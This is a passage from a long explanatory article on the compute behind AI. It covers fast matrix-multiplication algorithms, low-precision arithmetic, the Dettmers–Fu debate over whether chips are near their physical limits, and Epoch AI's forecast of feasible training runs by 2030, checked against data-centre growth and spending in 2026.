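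The exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with n. The total is a constant times n^2.25, and the constant can be enormous. If it were 1,000, the method would break even with the schoolbook one at n = 10,000, erasing the thousandfold saving there. If it were a million, the method would break even at n = 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would have 15,000 times as many entries as V3 has parameters. Quanta Magazine described the record-holding methods of 2022 as of "purely theoretical interest" for this reason. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

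Strassen's method has a much smaller constant, but the hardware limits its gain. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) lists memory access and parallel computing among the factors that the exponent leaves out. One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, but the chip must fetch whole blocks from memory, add them, and write the results back. Its matrix units only multiply and accumulate, so they can't help much with this extra work. A mixture of experts reduces the gain further by dividing large matrices into smaller ones.

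Rounding error is the other obstacle. In the example, the schoolbook method gets 19 by adding 5 and 14, whereas Strassen's gets it from 65 + 8 − 24 − 30, so a 1% error in the 65 becomes an error of more than 3% in the answer. Repeating the method inside each block makes this worse. Strassen's method also adds entries before multiplying them, and the sums may not fit into 8 bits. Using 8-bit numbers can double the speed, so a developer who has to choose between 8-bit arithmetic and Strassen's method will choose 8-bit arithmetic.

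OpenAI's lower bound applies only to exact products. V3's training showed that language models can work with approximate ones, so the proof doesn't rule out approximate methods that need less computation.

### How far can precision fall?

Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of each number. That size can be halved only three more times, to a single bit, and the benefits may end sooner. In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the parameters of trained models from 16 bits to 8 or 4 and tested the models on problems that need several steps of reasoning. The 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 39.4%, down from 43.1% at 16 bits. In one comparison, the energy used per question rose from 520 joules to 1,111.

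The extra energy comes from converting numbers between formats. Chips such as the A100 can't multiply numbers in some compressed formats, so they must first expand every parameter back to 16 bits, which can take more time than the smaller numbers save. Han and colleagues calculated energy by multiplying the chip's rated maximum power by the running time, so their figures show only that the compressed models were slower. They expect the penalty to depend on the size of the model and the number of questions the chip handles at once. V3 avoided most of this penalty because the H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers directly. The loss of accuracy is harder to prevent, since a rounding error in an early step of reasoning can cause errors in every later step.

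### Does efficiency replace scale?

V3's efficiency was roughly in line with the existing trend, so it isn't proof that clever engineering makes huge amounts of computation unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen about sevenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated computation and was the better model, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by much less than the headlines about V3's cost implied.

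Many improvements also help only when a developer has a lot of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments and the published literature on other techniques explained less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain that the paper could explain came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Matrix multiplication is similar, because an algorithm with a lower exponent saves little work on small matrices and more on larger ones.

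This affects how people should interpret yearly rates of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that discovers the technique early and then scales up would credit the whole fourfold gain to better algorithms, although most of it required the extra computation. Davidson thinks this error is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their computation has grown much. The error can be larger in published long-run averages, which cover periods when computation grew much more.

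DeepSeek's experiments with small models also suggest that efficient training methods add to the benefits of scale rather than replace them. Guo and colleagues applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same model reached 72.6% when they trained it on R1's answers instead, a method called distillation, so the better result depended on first training a larger model. They concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

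## Tim Dettmers against Dan Fu: how close chips are to their physical limits

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did to train V3, can double a chip's speed, but designers can halve the number of bits only a few times. Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they have used up nearly all such tricks. In his December 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he estimated that scaling had one more year left, or perhaps two.

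Dan Fu replied within about a week in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. He argued that today's chips could do about ten times more useful work than they do.

### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts from the point that computation is a physical process, in which a chip has to bring numbers together from different places before it can combine them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed to combine numbers, but they help less with moving them. Dettmers says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. His example is a chip's caches, the small memories that hold numbers it will soon need. The L1, L2 and L3 caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the numbers have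 further to travel. He writes that it would be easy to build a chip that does 10^19 FLOP/s, but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to use that speed.

The square law is only roughly right. Delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length, since resistance and capacitance both increase with length, but designers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the growth nearly linear. The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that moving data takes a lot of time and energy and improves slowly.

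Dettmers then argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. After that, he says, designers added features that each gave a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, special units for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, hardware that copies blocks of data in the background, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. (The first three were already in Nvidia's data-centre chips of 2016 and 2017, so 2018 is approximate.) He concludes from his own research on number formats that little improvement remains after 4 bits, because any further change would either save memory but slow down arithmetic, or speed up arithmetic but use more memory. He expects improvements to whole racks of connected chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

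Meanwhile, each further gain in AI needs exponentially more resources. Dettmers sees the same pattern in other mature fields, such as particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled theories out. New ideas follow it too, because most refine older ones. As long as chips improved exponentially, they offset the exponential growth in resources that scaling needs, and developers got steady progress for steadily rising spending. Without better chips, the same progress requires spending to rise exponentially, which soon becomes impossible. Dettmers does say he believes in the scaling laws.

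The essay's title claims more than this argument could show. Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, and part of his case against it concerns robots. He argues that data from the physical world is expensive to collect and that many of the unsolved jobs, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth much. But a system could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, law and medicine without being able to do physical work. Even if chips stopped improving, we couldn't rule out such a system without knowing how much computation it needs.

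(In a January 2026 post, Dettmers disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his dictation.)

### What it costs to fetch a number

The best-known figures on moving data come from a 2014 lecture by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and describe an older generation of chips. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
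|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 64 bits from a small cache (8 kilobytes) | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a large cache (1 megabyte) | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from main memory | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Reading one 32-bit number from main memory therefore took as much energy as 140 to 280 multiplications with their additions.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does at most about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, or 0.7 picojoules per operation, including everything on the chip. Reading from high-bandwidth memory takes roughly 4 picojoules per bit, or 64 picojoules for a 16-bit parameter. When the chip serves a single user, fetching a parameter therefore takes about 45 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition that use it, which together take 1.4 picojoules.

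So Dettmers is right that moving data dominates energy use, at least when each fetch from memory serves few users. Reading a bit from high-bandwidth memory takes a fifth to a tenth of the energy in Horowitz's figures, but most of that saving came from putting the memory next to the processor, which designers can't do again.

### Fu's reply: chips that do a fifth of what they could

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's essay, in which he accepts that the constraints are real but thinks current systems are nowhere near them. Leading training runs, such as V3's, often use only about 20% of their chips' maximum speed, and chips used to generate answers often run at less than 10%. Training with 4-bit numbers could bring further gains. Fu also calls models a lagging indicator, because those available in late 2025 were trained on older hardware, before clusters of 100,000 or more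 of the newest chips came into use.

V3's 2,048 chips together did about 7 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s. A developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the company's best in late 2025, would get 10^20 FLOP/s, about 140 times as much, by running them at 20% of their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers. Doubling the utilisation to 40% and switching to 4-bit numbers would give another factor of six. But the largest single factor, nearly 50, comes from buying more chips, and Dettmers expects that kind of growth to become unaffordable.

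The 20% figure also needs careful interpretation. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from another cloud company, gives 35% to 45% as normal for large training runs. Its engineers got above 60% with Meta's Llama 3.1 models on Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB300, without changing the models' architecture. The difference between 20% and Lambda's normal range may be mostly due to the maximum speed each is measured against. V3's utilisation, for example, was twice as high measured against its chips' 16-bit maximum as against their 8-bit one. A faster number format raises the maximum, so utilisation can fall even while training speeds up. V3's mixture of experts also made the chips spend time on communication, but it saved far more arithmetic than they could have done in that time, so designing for utilisation alone would have produced a worse model.

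Utilisation can't exceed 100% either, so the unused capacity Fu points to offers only a one-time gain. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% triples the useful computation, after which it can't double again.

### Why answering uses so little of the chip

When a model writes answers, the low figure has a physical cause. An H100 can do about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and provides two FLOP per token, which is one FLOP per byte. If the chip writes the next token for 32 users at once, each byte it fetches provides 32 FLOP. Utilisation then can't be higher than:

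32 / 295 ≈ 11%

ZeroEntropy's *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)* gives this calculation and describes an MFU of 8% to 10% as well optimised, since no kernel can exceed the limit. Much of the spare capacity Fu points to is therefore what Dettmers would call useless FLOP, because memory can't supply data fast enough to use it.

More users raise the limit. With 295 users generating text at once, loading the parameters would no longer limit the chip's speed, though loading the stored keys and values still could. V3 sends each token to only 8 of its 256 experts, so it would need about 32 times as many users, or more than 9,000. A company with millions of customers can serve that many at once across a large group of chips, but a university can't. Dettmers similarly observes that large models are cheap to run only for companies with a large user base, and he thinks better software could remove this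 advantage.

Better software can make a huge difference when the existing software is bad. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that programmers raised the output of AMD's MI355X chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of 110 in 26 days. Their first working version produced only 20 tokens per second on each chip, so the factor mostly reflects how slow that version was.

### The limit set by physics

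In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

An H100 uses about 240 million times as much for each 16-bit operation. Most of that gap isn't available to engineers, for several reasons.

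One operation involves many bits. If multiplying or adding two 16-bit numbers switches about a thousand logic gates, the gap per gate is a factor of about 240,000. Part of this gap is needed for reliability. Heat makes electrons move at random, and the chance that this flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, makes about 3 × 10^27 switches a year. To keep the expected number of accidental flips below one a year, E must be at least 63 kT, about 90 times Landauer's limit. Much of the rest of the gap comes from charging the wires between gates, current leaking through switched-off transistors, and moving data to and from memory.

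Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 how far conventional chips could still improve. Counting the energy for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage, they arrived at a maximum of about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which they put at about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. On its rated figures, the GB300 does about 10^13 per joule, less than 1/400 of the estimated limit. The larger gap doesn't show that chips have become less efficient, because Nvidia's 2023 chips couldn't do 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the original comparison must have relied on converting from other formats.

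Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues in which energy efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.34 a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take 18 years and a 400-fold one about 20. Gains lasting that long are hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that digital computation is close to its limits. But engineers may not know how to reach a theoretical maximum, and an estimate for processors is weak evidence about the separate memory chips that worry Dettmers most.

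### What the brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what an H100 draws. How much computation it does is very uncertain, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it, and most gave figures between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

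| Brain's speed in FLOP/s | FLOP per joule | Efficiency compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | About a third |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times |

The top estimate happens to be almost the same as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's maximum for conventional chips, although theirs is for 4-bit operations.

Dettmers has long cited the brain as a reason for pessimism about chips. In an older forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, he wrote that the brain computes many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will. Silicon that dense would overheat and be impractical to manufacture. The 2025 essay adds that the brain has also reached an energy limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply larger brains for both herself and her baby. But density matters less for a data centre than for a brain, because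 a company can spread the work across a building full of chips.

The estimates greatly affect what AI could be used for. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a single H100 at full speed would match it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a far worse case, in which every remote-controlled robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs, and accepts that AI could then hardly replace people with robots.

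The brain reasons generally on 20 watts, so no law of physics forbids it. But transistors may not be able to do it on so little power, and training on text and reinforcement learning may not lead to general reasoning at all. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 20 years, twice what GPT-3's training took. It uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in that time, compared with 1,290 for GPT-3's training. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute was 160 to 800 times the brain's, and it still did badly at competition mathematics. If that estimate of the brain is right, present methods waste most of their computation, and better methods could matter more than better chips. If the true figure is 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4.5 had only 2 to 8 times the brain's computation, and the case against the methods is much weaker. Neither calculation includes evolution, which did a lot of the brain's training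 before birth.

### Dollars and watts since 2018

Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is wrong on the available data. Epoch AI averaged over all the AI chips sold each quarter and found that a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. By the same measure, the GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is also about 49% a year over nine years.

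Some of the 37-fold gain came from the matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The V100, the chip OpenAI used to train GPT-3, already had them, so it is a fairer starting point. If a V100 cost about $10,000 when new, the GB300 offers roughly nine times as much performance per dollar.

Progress has been uneven, which may explain why people disagree about it. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit margin. Competition could therefore make computation cheaper without any physical improvement in the chips.

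Efficiency per watt looks better for Dettmers. The table uses Nvidia's rated maximum power and speed for each chip.

| Chip | Year | Picojoules per 16-bit operation | Picojoules per operation in the fastest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2.4 | 2.4 (16-bit) |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.3 | 1.3 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.71 | 0.35 (8-bit) |
| GB200 | 2024 | 0.48 | 0.12 (4-bit) |
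| GB300 | 2025 | 0.56 | 0.09 (4-bit) |

Energy per operation fell about 26-fold from the V100 to the GB300, but only 4.3-fold when both chips use 16-bit numbers. The remaining factor of six came from using numbers with fewer bits, and little more can be gained that way. At 16 bits, the GB300 uses slightly more energy per operation than the chip before it.

Memory speed has also fallen behind arithmetic speed, as Dettmers says it must. If we count only the time spent fetching parameters, a V100 had to serve about 140 users at once to reach its maximum speed, and an H100 has to serve about 295. A GB300 working with 4-bit numbers has to serve about 470.

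### One year into the forecast

Dettmers's two-year forecast runs until December 2027, so it is only half tested. Nvidia announced its next generation, Rubin, in January 2026, with more than twice the GB300's speed for 4-bit training and nearly three times its memory bandwidth. Better high-bandwidth memory was one of the few improvements Dettmers still expected, but a gain that large is hard to call meaningless. Google's chips improved too. Epoch AI found that shipments of the TPUs that Broadcom makes with Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped became about 20% more powerful.

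Epoch AI's *Data Insights* supports Fu's side. It reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from software, memory, numbers with fewer bits or better-connected racks. Dettmers had expected racks to keep improving for a while, so the figure doesn't count entirely against him. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training with 4-bit numbers, previously only a prospect, now works with accuracy close to that of 16-bit numbers.

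Scaling hasn't stopped so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in an update from November, put the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If chips stopped improving, growth would slow but not end at once. Heffernan cites a breakdown by Epoch AI in which faster chips contributed a factor of 1.4 a year, more chips 1.7 and longer training runs 1.5. The last two factors depend on money, electricity and how long developers are willing to wait, which are also limited.

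Dettmers also suspected in 2025 that Google's Gemini models marked the start of a plateau in what AI can do. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 then rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 81% in December.

### What the two have said since

Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 (*The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026). Dettmers again emphasised the resources needed to move data, while Fu again pointed to unused capacity and models that lag behind the hardware. They agreed that AI agents had become very useful. Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he considered one of the hardest tests. If so, agents can help recover the unused capacity he described.

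In *The best model for your team?*, an interview later that year, Dettmers said that gains on individual GPUs were gone and that progress had moved to racks. He thought the price of tokens might fall a little further and then rise as demand outgrew what the hardware could supply. His own token use was doubling about every ten days.

Dettmers's own laboratory has since produced some of the best evidence that software has room to improve. In January 2026 he wrote in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that research on shorter number formats was reaching diminishing returns, which was one reason he had left it. In September, *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) announced a system that stores a model's parameters in an average of 1.5 bits each and, by his account, produces high-quality output. An AI agent optimised the kernels for Apple computers without human feedback during the process.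 On those computers, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, generated 450 tokens per second.

At 16 bits per parameter, fetching the active parameters separately for each token would take about 2.7 trillion bytes per second, most of what an H100's memory can deliver. At 1.5 bits, it takes about 250 billion, but the processor must convert the parameters into a format it can multiply. Dettmers had predicted this kind of trade-off, which saves memory but adds arithmetic. It's a very good one for a person using a model alone at home, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

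## Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, checked against the data centres of 2026

If chips stop improving, as Dettmers expects, developers can still buy more of them if there is enough manufacturing capacity, power and money. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how far this could go, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The forecast covers technical feasibility and leaves open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

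### Four limits on the largest run

Epoch AI looked at electricity, chip production, training data and the delays inside a training run. For electricity and chips, it projected the 2030 supply, assumed that one company could use 10% to 40% of it for a single run, and calculated how much arithmetic that run could do in two to nine months.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
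|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 has.

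**Electricity.** Epoch AI's estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

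To see if one company could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts, probably spread over several sites.

The run would need chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate was that 100 million would be available for it. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Making the processors was less of a problem, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the capacity of suitable production lines.

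**Data.** At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of this size needs about 800 trillion tokens, more than most estimates of the stock of good public text. Developers would have to repeat text, generate more, or add images and video. Epoch AI guessed that an image or a second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens, which would add about 400 trillion tokens. It's unclear how much images and video help a model reason.

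In a later paper with EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The top of this range is well above 6 gigawatts partly because the two organisations expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, so developers would need more chips running at once. They projected demand without checking in detail whether anyone could supply it.

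### Why more chips can't always make training faster

With unlimited chips, a training run would still take time, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall. One version of its calculation goes like this:

1. The training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, and the next batch needs the adjusted parameters. Batches must therefore run one after another.
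2. Within a batch, each layer needs the previous layer's output. A layer does four matrix multiplications in sequence on the way forward, and Epoch AI counts four more on the way back.
3. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds to run, plus 9.2 to share the result between the chips in a server. Eight of them take about 110 microseconds, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120.
4. A model with 700 trillion parameters needs 14,000 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla rule. In batches of 60 million tokens, that makes about 230 million batches.
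5. To finish in nine months, each batch can take only 0.1 seconds, which is enough for about 840 layers.

Larger models usually have more layers, and Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. On that assumption, the largest model that could be trained in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

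The same assumptions give a general rule. If B is the number of tokens in a batch, T the length of the run and t the delay per layer, the largest possible run is proportional to:

(B × T / t)^1.5

If each multiplication is spread over many servers, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds per layer and Epoch AI's limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Doubling the batch size would raise the limit 2.8-fold, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns from each adjustment. Even the lowest estimate in the table is 15 times the compute of the forecast run.

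Distance between sites matters less. A signal takes about 110 milliseconds to go twice round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, which allows 240 million adjustments in 300 days. To exchange those adjustments, the sites would also need very fast connections, which Epoch AI thought would be cheap compared with the chips.

### What Grok 4 took

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's. A rough calculation gives the resources this required:

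- **Chip time.** An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit maximum does 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The run would take 1.25 × 10^12 seconds on one chip, or about 350 million chip-hours.
- **Days.** xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s from February 2025. If all of them worked on the run, it would take 72 days.
- **Electricity.** Doubling an H100's maximum of 700 watts for other equipment, adding 20% for cooling and power conversion, and taking three-quarters of the result as the average gives nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 440 gigawatt-hours for the run.
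- **Cost.** At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $700 million.

Epoch AI published lower figures of 246 million chip-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours and $490 million. These imply that each chip did 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 56% of its 16-bit maximum or 28% of its 8-bit maximum. A rate of 56% would be unusually high for a large run, so xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for some of the work. The estimates of both FLOP and chip-hours depend on xAI's vague public statements, so a difference of this size isn't surprising.

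By Epoch AI's figure, the run used 240 times as much electricity as GPT-3's to do 1,600 times as much arithmetic. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million. That was at most an eighth of the total cost, most of which went on chips.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. Informal estimates for the leading models of spring 2026 are around 10^27 FLOP, based on the number of chips their developers could have used. The hardware for runs of that size existed. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, which together would take nearly as much computation as training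 Grok 4.

### A one-gigawatt site

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Running at 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks or complete a training run of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. At that speed, the training run that Epoch AI forecast for 2030 would take about 23 years.

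The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

The table compares these amounts of power with the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produced on average in 2023. The figure for Grok 4 is an estimated average, and the others are mostly maximum capacities, which data centres don't use all the time.

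| | Gigawatts | Compared with average US output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training, on 200,000 chips | 0.26 | 0.05% |
| New Carlisle | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Largest training run in 2030, forecast | 4 to 16 | 0.8% to 3.4% |
| All the world's AI data centres, end of 2025 | 30 | 6% |
| US AI data centres by 2030, if the trend continues | 100 | 21% |

The 30-gigawatt figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the 100-gigawatt figure from Ostrovsky. AI used a few percent of America's electricity in mid-2026, less than lighting, so the single run that Epoch AI forecast would be a small load for the country, though a huge one for any local grid. The growth of the whole AI industry is a much bigger problem, because 100 gigawatts is close to the average power used by all American industry in 2025.

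### Two years into the forecast

To get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, training compute must grow 400-fold, or threefold a year over the five and a half years to the end of 2030. If the largest run so far used about 10^27 FLOP, compute must grow 3.8-fold a year over the remaining four years. Both rates are below the recent trend of about fivefold a year, so the forecast doesn't require growth to speed up.

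**Chip production is ahead of what the forecast requires.** Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. At the recent growth rate, it would buy about 33 million more in 2026. Even if annual sales then stayed flat, the total would pass 100 million in 2028, and a company with a fifth of the world's chips would have the 20 million it needs.

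**Power has grown faster than Epoch AI expected.** The forecast allowed for 30 gigawatts of American AI data centres in 2030. The world had that much capacity by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts America's share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72%. The United States therefore probably had about two-thirds of the forecast capacity five years early.

**The largest site is growing fast enough for the 2030 forecast, though plans suggest a slowdown.** According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the record-holding site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026, Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents that July and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If computing power kept doubling at that pace, about every ten months, a single site would reach 20 million in early 2030. Plans can slip. OpenAI's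 Stargate project aims for more than 9 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and it had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026.

**Training runs can't keep getting longer.** Epoch AI found that they have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date and the run lasts L years. Its useful computation is then proportional to:

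L × e^(−gL)

Here g is the rate at which chips and methods improve. The expression is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold a year. This makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, so the best length L is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months.

If training runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips, the compute used in the largest run would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold. Starting from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, it would reach about 7 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2030, a third of the forecast.

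Epoch AI made most of these measurements as well as the forecast, but it based many of the measurements on company accounts, permits and satellite images, which other people can check.

### Customers compete with training for chips

Chips can't serve users and train new models at the same time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could generate with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It modelled Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. These chips could generate up to 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are common when agents work on large programs.

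Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For long inputs, demand may therefore already exceed supply. For short inputs, even the high estimate leaves a fivefold surplus, but at these growth rates it would disappear in about a year and a half. The demand estimates are rough because nobody knows how many of today's tokens come from models this large.

There are other signs of a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's customers were facing usage limits and outages because its capacity had fallen behind demand. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that the chipmaker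 TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but its customers still wanted more.

A shortage raises the cost of using chips for training, but it also gives companies the revenue to buy more. So far the second effect seems to be stronger, since spending on new data centres has kept rising.

### Who pays

The five largest builders of data centres are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's finding that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), this happened sooner, in the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion a year to $1.2 billion. Analysts' forecasts of AI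 capital spending for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

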